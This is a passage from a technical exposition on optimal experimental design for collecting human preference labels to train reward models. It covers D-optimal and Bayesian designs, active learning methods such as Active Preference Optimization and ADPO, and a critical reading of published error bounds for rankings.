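There are three weights, but adding the same number to all of them changes no score difference, so only θ₁ − θ₃ and θ₂ − θ₃ can be estimated. The 99 common pairs give information about θ₁ − θ₃, and the rare pair about θ₂ − θ₃. If a share w of the questions goes to the rare pair, then in terms of these two differences

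$$V=\begin{pmatrix}1-w&0\\0&w\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det V=w(1-w)$$

Under uniform sampling, w = 0.01, so the variance is 1/0.99 ≈ 1.01 for the common pairs and 1/0.01 = 100 for the rare one. The determinant is largest at w = 1/2, where both variances are 2. This equals the number of dimensions that the feature differences cover, so by the theorem the design is optimal. Kiefer and Wolfowitz mention a general rule that gives the same answer. When an optimal design measures at only as many points as there are weights to estimate, it measures equally often at each. The 99 common pairs count as one point here, and the developer can divide half of the questions among them in any way.

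For 1,000 questions about items with nearly equal scores, these are the standard errors of the predicted score differences:

| | Questions about the rare pair | Standard error, common pairs | Standard error, rare pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 10 | 0.064 | 0.632 |
| D-optimal design | 500 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

Uniform sampling would need 50,000 questions to reduce the rare pair's standard error to 0.089. The optimal design does not depend on the number of common pairs. With 999 common pairs, the rare pair's variance would be 1,000 under uniform sampling and still 2 under the D-optimal design.

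This makes the estimates for the other 99 pairs less precise. The variance averaged over all 100 pairs is 2 under both designs, so the only benefit is a lower worst-case variance. That is worthwhile if the rare item might be an unusually good response, or if the features that set it apart will matter for later responses. A developer who only wanted to order the common pairs would ask about the rare pair less often.

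### When uniform sampling is already optimal

Suppose the developer can also compare the (1, 0, 0) item with the (0, 1, 0) item. Under the equal split, the variance of this comparison is 2 + 2 = 4. This is above 2, so the equal split is no longer optimal. The best design now gives each of the three kinds of comparison a third of the questions, which makes all three variances 2.

The same holds for any number of items if each has its own score, unrelated to the others. Item i's feature vector then has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Only score differences matter, so N items leave N − 1 dimensions. If every pair is equally likely to be sampled, every pair has the same variance because the items are interchangeable. The average variance equals the number of dimensions, so each variance is N − 1. Uniform sampling is therefore D-optimal by the theorem.

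It is also the only D-optimal design for pairwise questions in this case. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that all optimal designs share the same design matrix, V. With free scores, each pair's probability appears in V as its own entry, with a minus sign, so V determines the design. For 100 items, the optimal design therefore needs all 4,950 pairs, which is exactly d(d + 1)/2 for d = 99.

When 100 items have nearly equal scores and each score is a separate parameter, predicting every score difference with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 1,600 pairwise answers. If ten features determine the scores instead, a D-optimal design needs about 160. Most of the reduction comes from assuming that items share features, and uniform sampling benefits from that assumption too. The design reduces the number further only when some directions in feature space are rare among the possible questions. Mukherjee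 and colleagues include uniform sampling among the methods they test because it is known to be competitive on real problems, where the features may be spread almost evenly.

A developer can estimate the possible gain before paying any raters by dividing the largest prediction variance under uniform sampling by d. The result is how many times larger the budget would have to be for uniform sampling to match the optimal design on its worst question. This factor is 50 for the 100 pairs with one rare comparison, 1.43 for the four responses, and 1 for items with free scores.

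### Rankings of three or more items

To include a subset of K items in the design, Thekumparampil and colleagues represent it by a matrix $A_S$ with one column for each pair of items in the subset. Each column is the difference between the two items' features, so the matrix has d rows and K(K − 1)/2 columns, and the subset contributes $A_SA_S^\top$ to V. For responses A, C and D, the calculation is

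$$A_S=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\1&-2&-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_SA_S^\top=\begin{pmatrix}14&-11\\-11&14\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns are the differences between A and C, A and D, and C and D.

There are four possible triples of the four responses. If raters always rank A, C and D, the prediction variances are as follows:

| Triple | Prediction variance |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.49 |
| A, B, D | 1.09 |
| A, C, D | 2 |
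| B, C, D | 1.76 |

None exceeds 2, so the D-optimal design consists of this one triple, repeated for the whole budget. Raters never see B, so the developer works out its score from its features, which is reasonable only if the features capture everything raters care about.

The best pairwise design leaves out the comparison of A with C, but a rater who ranks A, C and D makes it anyway. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a design over lists as a constrained design over vectors, because the vectors in a list always come together. The developer cannot keep the useful pairs in a subset and drop the rest. Building subsets from the best individual pairs can therefore give a poor design, so the developer has to compare whole subsets.

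The K(K − 1)/2 columns also cover at most K − 1 independent directions, because some differences are sums of others. With three items, for example, the difference between A and D is the sum of the differences between A and C and between C and D, so the three columns cover at most two independent directions. A design therefore needs at least d/(K − 1) different subsets to determine all the weights. With ten features and rankings of three, it needs at least five subsets, and 55 are always enough.

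Larger subsets can also make the design much shorter when every item has a free score. Seven items form 35 triples, and asking about all of them equally often is optimal by the same symmetry as before. But V depends only on how often each pair appears together, and the following seven triples contain each of the 21 pairs exactly once:

$$123,\quad 145,\quad 167,\quad 246,\quad 257,\quad 347,\quad 356$$

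Asking about these seven equally often gives the same V as asking about all 35. Statisticians call such an arrangement a balanced incomplete block design.

### From probabilities to a list of questions

An optimal design rarely gives whole numbers of questions. With a budget of ten, the design for the four responses assigns 4.57 questions to A and D, 4.29 to B and C, and 1.14 to C and D. Finding the best whole numbers directly is harder than finding the best probabilities. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that the exact solution depends on the number of measurements, and that D-optimality and G-optimality can then lead to different designs. They recommend solving for probabilities and adjusting the result, which loses only a factor of 1 + O(1/T). For ten questions, rounding to 5, 4 and 1 gives a determinant of 9.09, compared with 9.14 for the unrounded design.

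One safe method is to round up every nonzero allocation. Each question is then asked at least as often as the design requires, so no prediction variance can be higher than planned. Mukherjee and colleagues note that this adds at most d(d + 1)/2 questions to the budget. With two features, that is at most 3 questions, which is negligible for a budget of 1,000, but with 36 features it could be as many as 666. For 100 items with free scores, the design divides a budget of 1,000 into about a fifth of a question for each of the 4,950 pairs, so rounding up would mean asking about every pair.

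The alternative is to draw each question at random with the probabilities in the design, which works for any budget. Both Mukherjee and colleagues and Thekumparampil and colleagues do this. The counts then vary by chance, so for the four responses the expected determinant is (1 − 1/T) times the ideal one. That is 8.23 for ten questions, and with 1,000 questions it is only 0.1% below the ideal. In their error bounds, however, Mukherjee and colleagues assume that every question comes up exactly Tπ(S) times. They say that rounding would multiply the bounds by a factor of 1 + β, with β above zero, and they leave this factor out to keep the proofs simple.

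## How can questions be chosen before the preferences are known?

A comparison provides little information about the weights θ if the rater is almost certain to prefer one particular item. Its Fisher information contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater prefers the first item, and this factor shrinks quickly as the gap between the two items' scores grows. The developer can't tell which comparisons have a large gap without knowing θ.

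| Score gap | Raters who pick the favourite | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

The D-optimal design for the four responses leaves this factor out. It assigns 46% of the questions to comparing A with D, because their features differ most. With the true weights of (2, 1), their scores differ by 4, so nearly every rater would pick A.

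### The best gap with a single feature

Suppose that items have only one feature and that two of them differ by z, so their score gap is u = zθ. The information about θ in one answer is

$$z^2\,p(1-p)=\frac{u^2\,p(1-p)}{\theta^2}$$

Since θ is the same for every question, the best question has the largest u²p(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives u tanh(u/2) = 2, so the best gap u is about 2.4, where 92% of raters pick the favourite.

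| Score gap u | u²p(1 − p) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 96% |
| 2.4 | 0.44 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.28 | 64% |
| 6 | 0.09 | 20% |

A small change in θ barely affects raters' answers when the gap is small, because they still split almost evenly, or when it is very large, because they still nearly all agree. A design based on feature differences alone always picks the widest difference. It rates a question with a gap of 6 as six times as informative as one with a gap of 2.4, when the wider question is only a fifth as informative.

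When items have several features, two items can differ greatly and still have the same score. With weights of (2, 1), feature differences of (1, −2) and (10, −20) both give a score gap of zero. Raters split evenly in both cases, but the larger difference gives a hundred times as much information. Large feature differences are therefore a problem only when they also produce a large score gap.

Longer rankings can partly offset the information lost when two items' scores are far apart. In the one-feature case, if a rater compares items with scores of 6 and 0, adding a third item with a score of 3 makes the answer about ten times as informative, because the rater then has to choose between items that are only 3 points apart.

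### Replacing the unknown factor with a lower bound

Mukherjee and colleagues assume that θ and every feature vector have length at most 1. All scores then lie between −1 and 1, so no gap exceeds 2. This is below the peak at 2.4, so in the one-feature case the widest difference is always the best choice, and leaving out p(1 − p) doesn't change that choice.

With more features the factor can still change which design is best, but it stays between 0.105 and 0.25. Mukherjee and colleagues replace it with a constant that it can never fall below. For two items,

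$$p(1-p)=\frac{e^{s_i}e^{s_j}}{(e^{s_i}+e^{s_j})^2}\;\ge\;\frac{e^{-1}e^{-1}}{(e+e)^2}=\frac{e^{-4}}{4}\approx 0.0046$$

The numerator on the right is computed with both items at the lowest possible score, and the denominator with both at the highest. No pair of items can meet both conditions at once, so the constant is 23 times smaller than the true minimum of 0.105. This doesn't affect the choice of questions, because multiplying every design's matrix by the same constant leaves the best design unchanged. It only makes the guarantees on the estimate's error weaker than they need to be. A similar argument covers longer rankings.

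How much can a developer lose this way? Let m be the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the available pairs, and let $M_\pi$ be the true average information under a design π. In every direction, $M_\pi$ is at least m times the design matrix $V_\pi$ and at most a quarter of it. Write $\pi_V$ for the design that maximises det V and $\pi_*$ for the one that maximises det M. Then

$$\det M_{\pi_V}\ge m^d\det V_{\pi_V}\ge m^d\det V_{\pi_*}\ge(4m)^d\det M_{\pi_*}$$

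The volume of the uncertainty region depends jointly on the number of questions and the determinant, so $\pi_V$ needs at most 1/(4m) times as many questions as the best design to reach the same volume. This bound is 2.4 times if gaps never exceed 2, 14 times if they reach 4, and 101 times if they reach 6.

These are worst cases. For the four responses, whose largest gap is 4, the best design at the true weights divides the questions equally between B against C and C against D. The design based on feature differences needs 56% more questions to shrink the region to the same area. Asking about every pair equally often takes only 3% more questions than the feature-difference design at the true weights, whereas it would take 34% more if all scores were equal.

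*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) criticises such designs because they are not guaranteed to be optimal for the actual preference model. Its method selects both the conversation and the person who judges it by maximising a determinant that includes an estimate of p(1 − p).

### Designing for a guess

Statisticians call a design local if it is optimal for one guessed value of θ. The developer uses the guess to calculate p(1 − p) for each question, multiplies the question's outer product by that number, and maximises the determinant as before. If the guess is right, no other design gives a smaller uncertainty region, at least when there are many answers.

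A design based on a wrong guess of the weights can do worse than uniform sampling. The fitted weights in the first example were (1, 1.2), and a developer who took them as correct would expect the scores of A and D to differ by only 0.6. The local design for these weights assigns 49% of the questions to A against D, 48% to C against D and 3% to A against C. At the true weights, it needs 85% more questions than the best design, which is more than uniform sampling needs.

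In the one-feature case, guessing too low a weight loses more information than guessing too high by the same factor. A developer who wants a gap of 2.4 and guesses twice the true weight will choose items with a true gap of 1.2, and each answer then gives 58% of the maximum information. Guessing half the true weight leads to a gap of 4.8 and 42% of the maximum. When the guess is wrong by a factor of three, the figures are 31% for guessing too high and 9% for guessing too low. A developer who is unsure how consistent the raters are should therefore assume they are fairly consistent and avoid the widest differences between items.

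### Averaging over many guesses

Instead of relying on one guess, a developer can describe the uncertainty about θ with a probability distribution, called a prior, and choose the design with the best average result:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\log\det M_\pi(\theta)\right]$$

This is a Bayesian D-optimal design. The objective is concave because it is an average of concave functions, so a version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz check still works. For each pair, the developer computes the prediction variance with $M_\pi(\theta)$ in place of $V_\pi$, multiplies it by p(1 − p), and averages the result over the prior. At the optimum, no pair's average exceeds d.

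Suppose the developer considers the weights (2, 1) and (1, 1.2) equally likely. The table compares the resulting design with the others when the true weights are (2, 1).

| Design | Share of questions | Questions needed, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Local, correct guess | B–C 50%, C–D 50% | 1.00 |
| Average of the two guesses | A–D 29%, B–C 33%, C–D 38% | 1.20 |
| Feature differences only | A–D 46%, B–C 43%, C–D 11% | 1.56 |
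| Uniform | each pair 17% | 1.61 |
| Local, wrong guess | A–C 3%, A–D 49%, C–D 48% | 1.85 |

If the true weights were (1, 1.2) instead, the averaged design would need 9% more questions than the best design for those weights. It does well in both cases partly because the prior includes the true weights.

Marketing researchers have long worked on this problem, because they ask consumers to choose between hypothetical products to learn how much each feature matters. Huber and Zwerina (1996) used prior guesses about the features' weights to build choice sets whose options are similarly attractive. Sándor and Wedel (2001) took their prior from managers' beliefs, and Kessels, Goos and Vandebroek (2006) compared Bayesian designs under several criteria, including D- and G-optimality.

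For a reward model, the prior could come from an earlier round of data or from cheap machine labels. Even a prior centred on zero, which favours no feature, is useful because its spread determines how often a long feature difference is expected to produce a one-sided answer. Using a prior takes more computation, since the developer has to evaluate the determinant at many values of θ for every design considered.

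### Active Preference Optimization

A developer can also start without a guess and use the answers to improve the later questions. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, propose a method that does this after every answer. It starts with an estimate of θ = 0 and repeats four steps:

1. Build an information matrix H from the questions asked so far. Each past question contributes p(1 − p) times the outer product of its feature difference z, with p calculated from the current estimate. A small multiple of the identity matrix makes H invertible from the start.
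2. For every prompt and every pair of responses to it, calculate the uncertainty $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$.
3. Ask a rater about the pair with the greatest uncertainty.
4. Refit θ to all the answers, subject to a limit on its length.

When the budget runs out, the developer averages the estimates from all rounds and uses the average to pick the best response to each prompt.

The method weights the past questions in H by p(1 − p), but not the question it is about to ask. With a single feature, it would therefore always choose the widest difference, even if the gap were 6. Its aim is closer to G-optimality, because it asks about the score difference that is currently least certain, whether or not the answer is likely to be informative.

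Das and colleagues give an example in which random selection does badly. There are N prompts with two responses each. The features of the better response minus those of the worse one equal (1, 0) for every prompt but one, and (−1/2, √3/2) for the remaining prompt. The true weights point in the direction (1/2, √3/2), so the score gap is the same for every prompt, and Das and colleagues set it to log(N − 1), or 6.9 for 1,000 prompts. With a gap this large and a budget T much smaller than N, random selection will probably miss the unusual prompt, and raters will probably choose the better response every time. The fitted weights then point in the direction (1, 0), and the model scores the worse response to the unusual prompt higher. This happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. Active Preference Optimization would ask about the unusual prompt by the second round, because after an answer about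 any other prompt, the unusual one is the most uncertain.

They also prove that the score lost by picking the wrong response shrinks like 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound grows with the square root of κ, the reciprocal of the smallest possible p(1 − p). κ is 9.5 for gaps of at most 2 and about 405 for gaps of at most 6.

For their experiments, Das and colleagues used a simpler version that asks the most uncertain questions in batches and replaces H with the plain sum of the outer products, which takes less computation to update. With fixed features, neither the sum nor the uncertainties depend on anyone's answers, so a developer could work out the whole list of questions before the first rater starts. The simpler version doesn't update the uncertainties within a batch, so it can pick several nearly identical questions for the same batch.

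In the first experiment, the language model GPT-2 completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier replaced raters, preferring the more positive completion. A reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 available pairs was more accurate when the method chose the pairs than one trained on 40% chosen at random. Das and colleagues then used both kinds of reward model to train language models, with 10% of the pairs for their method and 40% for random selection. Completions from the models trained with their method won 60% of the comparisons.

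The second experiment used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues and the language model Gemma 2B. Scores from an existing reward model were treated as the true ones. Das and colleagues built a pool of 8,000 pairs, of which 4,500 had a score gap below 1, 2,500 a gap between 1 and 3, and 1,000 a larger gap. They expected random selection to do badly on this mix. Their method produced a more accurate reward model than random selection did. With 2,000 pairs each, the language model from their method again won 60% of comparisons against the one from random selection.

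These experiments support choosing questions by their features. They don't test whether estimating p(1 − p) helps, because the version that Das and colleagues ran leaves it out. But the dialogue data suggest that large gaps are common. Of the roughly 17,300 pairs that Das and colleagues sorted before building the pool, about 3,300 had a gap above 3. If the reward model's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, almost a fifth of the pairs have a p(1 − p) below 0.045, which is less than half the minimum under the assumptions of Mukherjee and colleagues.

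### Active learning for direct preference optimisation

Kveton, Li and colleagues apply the estimated factor to new questions as well as old ones in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). In direct preference optimisation, a response's score is β, a constant the developer sets, times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when training began.

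To get a linear model, Kveton and colleagues treat everything except the last layer of the language model as fixed. The probability of a response is then proportional to the exponential of $\phi^\top\theta$, where φ contains the features that the last layer receives. Write z for the feature difference between two responses and b for the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities under the original model. The score gap is β(z^⊤θ − b), and one answer gives the information

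$$\beta^2\,p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

Their algorithm, ADPO, refits θ to the answers so far, calculates p for every prompt that no rater has judged, and asks about the one that would raise the log-determinant of the information matrix most. This is the prompt with the largest value of

$$\beta^2\,p(1-p)\,z^\top H^{-1}z$$

so the developer doesn't have to calculate any determinants. After each question, the algorithm adds its estimated information to H. Raters judge each prompt at most once.

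ADPO differs from Active Preference Optimization in the factor p(1 − p) in this formula. If the current estimate implies that nearly all raters would prefer the same response, ADPO gives the prompt low priority, even if the score gap is very uncertain. In the one-feature case, it favors score gaps near 2.4 over the widest feature difference. Before any answers arrive, a developer can start from θ = 0. If the original model also gives the two responses to each prompt equal probability, p(1 − p) is 0.25 everywhere, and the first choices depend only on feature differences.

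Refitting after every answer would be slow, so in their experiments Kveton and colleagues refit only after 2, 4, 8, 16 answers and so on, or nine times in 1,000 answers. They also consider only 256 randomly chosen prompts at each step instead of the whole collection. Between refits, the algorithm can update H without waiting for answers, because the update uses only the features and the old estimate. A developer could therefore send raters all the questions between two refits at once, which is fairly close to the weekly deliveries of a typical data contract.

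The algorithm in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead gathers candidate pairs into a batch until the determinant of their design matrix has grown by a fixed factor. It then uses a greedy D-optimal design to select the pairs that raters will judge. The determinant grows proportionally more slowly as data accumulate, so later batches tend to be longer.

A second algorithm, ADPO+, is for developers who have already collected all the answers but lack the compute to train on all of them. It estimates θ once from the full dataset and then selects the most informative part, which reduces computation but not labelling.

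Kveton and colleagues prove that, for both algorithms, the largest error in the predicted score gaps shrinks like d/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the prompts and responses are diverse enough. The proof assumes that θ and z have length at most 1 and that b lies between −1 and 1, so no gap can exceed 2β. With β = 0.1, for example, the largest possible gap is 0.2 and p(1 − p) always lies between 0.2475 and 0.25, so estimating p(1 − p) makes almost no difference. The estimate becomes useful when β is larger or the gaps exceed these limits. Kveton and colleagues report that their algorithms performed well on simulated log-linear models and on large language models.

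Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also include p(1 − p) in their design, but divide each question's uncertainty by its score gap because they aim to predict the direction of every preference correctly.

### Does estimating the factor help?

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 400 prompts, two responses to each and 36 features. Every method had 500 answers. Their own design used only feature differences. The plug-in designs began the same way, but after 100, 200, 300 or 400 answers they switched to a local design based on an estimate of θ. For comparison, they also ran a local design based on the true θ, which no developer would know in practice. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

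| Design | Largest squared prediction error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Feature differences only | 15.8 | 0.107 |
| Plug-in after 400 answers | 19.8 | 0.104 |
| Plug-in after 300 answers | 30.5 | 0.103 |
| Plug-in after 200 answers | 65.8 | 0.114 |
| Plug-in after 100 answers | 100.4 | 0.142 |
| True θ | 9.2 | 0.092 |

All the plug-in designs had larger prediction errors than the simple design. Two of them had slightly lower ranking losses, but the differences were about the size of the standard errors. Mukherjee and colleagues found no strong evidence for adopting plug-in designs, which are also harder to implement and analyse.

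Knowing θ helped: the design based on the true θ had a 42% lower prediction error and a 14% lower ranking loss than the simple one. The plug-in designs did not achieve this improvement. Score gaps too small for p(1 − p) to matter do not seem to explain this, because they should make every design perform about equally well. The gaps may still have been small. If the simulated weights were uniform between 0 and 1, θ had a length of about 3.5, well above the limit of 1 in the theory, but a typical gap would have been only about 0.8, where p(1 − p) is 0.21, because random feature differences mostly point in directions other than θ.

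Poor estimates are the more likely cause. After 100 answers, there are fewer than three answers for each of the 36 weights. A plug-in design based on such an estimate can wrongly treat some questions as having obvious answers and rarely include them, which would leave large errors in the predictions for those questions. The prediction error fell steadily as the developer waited longer before estimating θ, which fits this explanation. But waiting also leaves fewer questions to choose with the new design.

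Reliable estimates can take a very large number of answers. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a method by Mason and colleagues for a related problem, where the initial estimate took at least 6,536 rounds with only three weights. They also note that Das and colleagues analysed a method with estimated weights but tested one without them, and take this as a sign that the estimated version isn't practical. The only reason Das and colleagues gave was the amount of computation required.

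In the simulation, the developer changed the design only once and treated a single estimate of the weights as exact. ADPO refits repeatedly, so later answers can correct an early mistake. A developer could also use a Bayesian design, averaging over the weights that remain plausible after each batch. With few answers, a wide range of weights would still be plausible, so the design would be less likely to neglect a question because of one bad estimate.

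## How many answers do the guarantees require?

Researchers have proved how fast the errors of a model fitted to D-optimal questions shrink as answers accumulate, but the number of answers the proofs require is far too large to use as a budget. The main results for rankings come from Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024). An earlier version of their paper, *Optimal Design for Human Feedback*, contained different bounds, and the changes affect later work that relied on the earlier bounds.

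### Splitting the error in two

Let z be the feature difference between two items, so that $z^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)$ is the error in their predicted score gap. Let Σ be the design matrix V divided by K(K − 1)/2, the number of pairs in a question. Squaring the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality that motivates G-optimality then gives

$$\left(z^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)\right)^2\le \underbrace{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}_{\text{design factor}}\;\times\;\underbrace{(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta)}_{\text{fitting error}}$$

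The sum of the design factor over all pairs in a question equals K(K − 1)/2 times the question's prediction variance. By the matrix version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, that variance is at most d under a D-optimal design, so the sum is at most dK(K − 1)/2.

For the fitting error, Zhu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta)\le \frac{C\,K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{T}$$

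where C does not depend on K, d or T. Their argument compares the slope of the log-likelihood with its curvature. At the true weights, the slope is zero on average, but the randomness in raters' answers tilts it and moves the maximum away from θ. The maximum moves less when the curvature is large. If g is the slope per answer at θ, and the curvature per answer is at least γΣ in every direction, then

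$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta)}\le\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g}$$

The term $g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g$ shrinks like 1/T because independent errors average out. Multiplying the design factor by the fitting error gives the main theorem of Mukherjee and colleagues:

$$\max_S\sum_{i<j;\;i,j\in S}\left((x_i-x_j)^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)\right)^2=O\!\left(\frac{K^6\,(d^2+d\log(1/\delta))}{T}\right)$$

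The left side is the total squared error over the pairs in the worst question, which may be one that no rater answered. Doubling the number of answers halves the bound. The bound does not depend on the number of possible questions, so it is the same for six pairs as for 17 trillion subsets.

### Why longer rankings make the bound worse

The factor K⁶ is 64 for pairwise comparisons and one million for rankings of ten items. Taken literally, the theorem would require 15,625 times as many rankings of ten items as pairwise comparisons for the same guarantee, even though each ranking contains more information.

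Part of the increase comes from adding up more errors, since ten items form 45 pairs. This accounts for about K² of the K⁶. The other K⁴ comes from the bound on the fitting error, and it is much too pessimistic. When all scores are equal and T is large, the Fisher information gives the exact expected error. Under a D-optimal design, the average squared error per pair in the worst question is

$$\frac{2}{K-H_K}\cdot\frac{d}{T},\qquad H_K=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K$$

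| Items ranked | Pairs in a question | K⁶ | Exact total error (multiple of d/T) | Exact average error per pair (multiple of d/T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 64 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 729 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 15,625 | 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,000,000 | 12.7 | 0.28 |

As K increases from 2 to 10, the exact average error falls by a factor of 14, while K⁴ rises by a factor of 625.

The proof's bounds on the curvature and the slope are both loose. A ranking of ten items involves nine real choices, and each adds curvature, but Mukherjee and colleagues keep only the first in their lower bound. With equal scores, the first choice contributes 0.45Σ out of a total of 3.5Σ. The bound on the slope is looser. With equal scores, the expected value of $g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g$ is d(K − H_K)/(2T), which is 14 times larger for K = 10 than for K = 2, but the bound allows it to be 625 times larger.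 With the exact value for the slope, the fitting error would grow in proportion to K instead of K⁴, even if the curvature bound still counted only the first choice.

Zhu and colleagues say that their bound is probably loose in K. They were mainly interested in short rankings, for which K⁴ is a modest constant. They also proved a bound without K⁴ for the estimator that splits each ranking into pairs. But splitting is less precise when there are many answers, so the less precise method has the better bound. Zhu and colleagues attribute this mismatch to their analysis of the full likelihood.

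A developer who wants a better guarantee could therefore use the split estimator. Combining its bound with a D-optimal design gives a total error of order K²(d² + d log(1/δ))/T. The bound on the average error per pair is then the same for every K, so even this guarantee doesn't improve with longer rankings.

### Where the extra factor of d comes from

The exact errors in the table are proportional to d, while the theorem contains d². The difference comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which is exact only when the error in the weights points in the worst direction for the pair in question. The error is actually spread over d directions, and the score gap of any one pair depends on only one of them. The theorem must hold for every possible z at once, so its bound uses the worst direction.

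If the number of items is finite, we can instead bound the error for each pair separately and add up the probabilities that each bound fails. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that this reduces d² to d when raters score items, but introduces a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of feature vectors. The same step works approximately for rankings when there are many answers. With few answers, it needs a further argument because the fitted weights are not a linear function of the answers.

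The gain from bounding pairs separately depends on the number of features. For 100 items, bounding all 4,950 pairs separately with 95% confidence means allowing each squared error to reach about 24 times its variance. Covering every direction at once means allowing 51 times the variance with 36 features and about 4,250 times with 4,096 features. With ten features it means allowing 18 times, so bounding the pairs separately gains nothing.

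### From prediction errors to ranking mistakes

The fitted model puts two items in the wrong order only if the error in their predicted score gap is at least as large as the true gap Δ. Setting the error bound equal to Δ² and solving for δ therefore gives a bound on the probability of a mistake. Mukherjee and colleagues state it as

$$P(\text{wrong order})\le\exp\left(d-\frac{\Delta^2\,T}{C K^4 d}\right)$$

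Summing the bounds for individual pairs gives a bound on the expected number of pairs in the wrong order. Each pair's term falls exponentially in T times its squared gap, so a pair with half the gap needs four times as many answers for the same bound. Most of the remaining mistakes will be between items with nearly equal scores.

Because the exponent starts with d, the bound stays above 1, and so gives no information, until T exceeds CK⁴d²/Δ². The power of K also appears to be too low. The proof leaves out the factor K(K − 1)/2 that the proof of the prediction-error theorem includes, and restoring it changes K⁴ to K⁶. For pairwise comparisons (K = 2), the factor is 1, so the bound stays the same.

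Suppose a developer has 36 features and wants at most a 5% chance of misordering two items with a score gap of 0.5. If all scores are fairly close, the normal approximation requires about 1,600 pairwise answers, even for the pair that the design predicts least precisely. The theorem requires about 90,000 times C, where the constant C includes 1/γ². With the value of γ in the proof, 1/γ² is about 48,000, so the theorem requires more than four billion answers even if the rest of C is only 1. The crude lower bound on p(1 − p) accounts for a factor of about 500. In the simulation by Mukherjee and colleagues with the same number of features, 500 answers were enough to order about nine in ten pairs correctly.

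### Ranking a whole collection

Thekumparampil and colleagues extended these results to a collection of N items from which raters see K at a time. Their first proposition bounds the total squared error over all pairs in the collection:

$$\sum_{i<j}\left((x_i-x_j)^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)\right)^2=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{N^2K^4d^2\log(1/\delta)}{T}\right)$$

The tilde means the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The proof divides the items into blocks of K/2 and combines every two blocks into a subset of K. With 100 items and K = 10, this gives 20 blocks and 190 subsets. Each pair of items appears in at least one subset, and the theorem of Mukherjee and colleagues bounds the total error in each subset. The subsets are used only in the proof, so raters never need to rank them.

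The construction requires K to be even and N to be a multiple of K. A simpler argument gives the same powers of N and K without either condition. Every pair appears in the same number of K-item subsets, so the total error over the collection is at most N(N − 1)/(K(K − 1)) times the error in the worst subset.

There are about N²/2 pairs, so the bound on the average error per pair does not grow with N. Adding items does not increase the number of answers required, as long as the same d features describe the new items and the developer recomputes the design.

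The second proposition, in the December 2024 preprint, concerns the ranking loss:

$$R(T)\le\frac{4}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\exp\left(-\frac{T\kappa^2\Delta_{ij}^2}{2d}\right)$$

Here κ is a positive constant and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the score gap between items i and j. The preprint has the square of the feature difference z instead of $\Delta_{ij}^2$, but z is a vector, and Thekumparampil and colleagues seem to have meant the squared score gap.

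They take κ from an "Assumption 2" in the paper by Mukherjee and colleagues, and the exponential bound from a "Theorem 5.4". The current version of that paper has neither in this form. Mukherjee and colleagues now dispense with κ by assuming that all feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, and their exponent contains K⁴ and the additional d. The second proposition therefore doesn't follow from the current paper. A weaker result does:

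$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)]\le\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\exp\left(d-\frac{\Delta_{ij}^2\,T}{CK^4d}\right)$$

with K⁶ in place of K⁴ once the missing factor is restored. The ranking loss still falls exponentially, but the bound starts to be useful only after a number of answers proportional to d², where the preprint's version needs a number proportional to d. The first proposition is unaffected, because the current paper still contains the theorem behind it.

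The preprint's formula closely resembles a bound for scored items in *Optimal Design for Human Feedback*. The proof of that bound wrongly assumes that the model can reverse two items only if its estimate of one item's score is off by the full gap between their scores. Two errors of half the gap, in opposite directions, are enough. The current version corrects this, which changes 2d to 8d in the exponent and quadruples the number of answers required.

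The preprint's formula may still be roughly right for pairwise comparisons. If κ is the smallest possible p(1 − p), the normal approximation for large T gives an exponent of −TκΔ²/(2d). This is stronger than a result with κ² in place of κ, because κ is below 1. But none of these papers shows that the formula holds for a limited number of answers.

Thekumparampil and colleagues write in the abstract of the ICML 2025 version of their paper that the D-optimal design "minimizes the worst-case ranking loss under the estimated PL model". The argument in the preprint supports only the weaker claim that the design minimises one factor in an upper bound on the errors. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that their designs may not be optimal for ranking.

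### Could another method need fewer answers?

An upper bound shows that a method needs at most a certain number of answers. Only a lower bound can show that no other method could succeed with far fewer, and neither paper proves one for its designs. Mukherjee and colleagues believe their method is near-optimal, and Thekumparampil and colleagues call their ranking-loss bound "likely near-optimal", citing its similarity to a known result on finding the best of several options.

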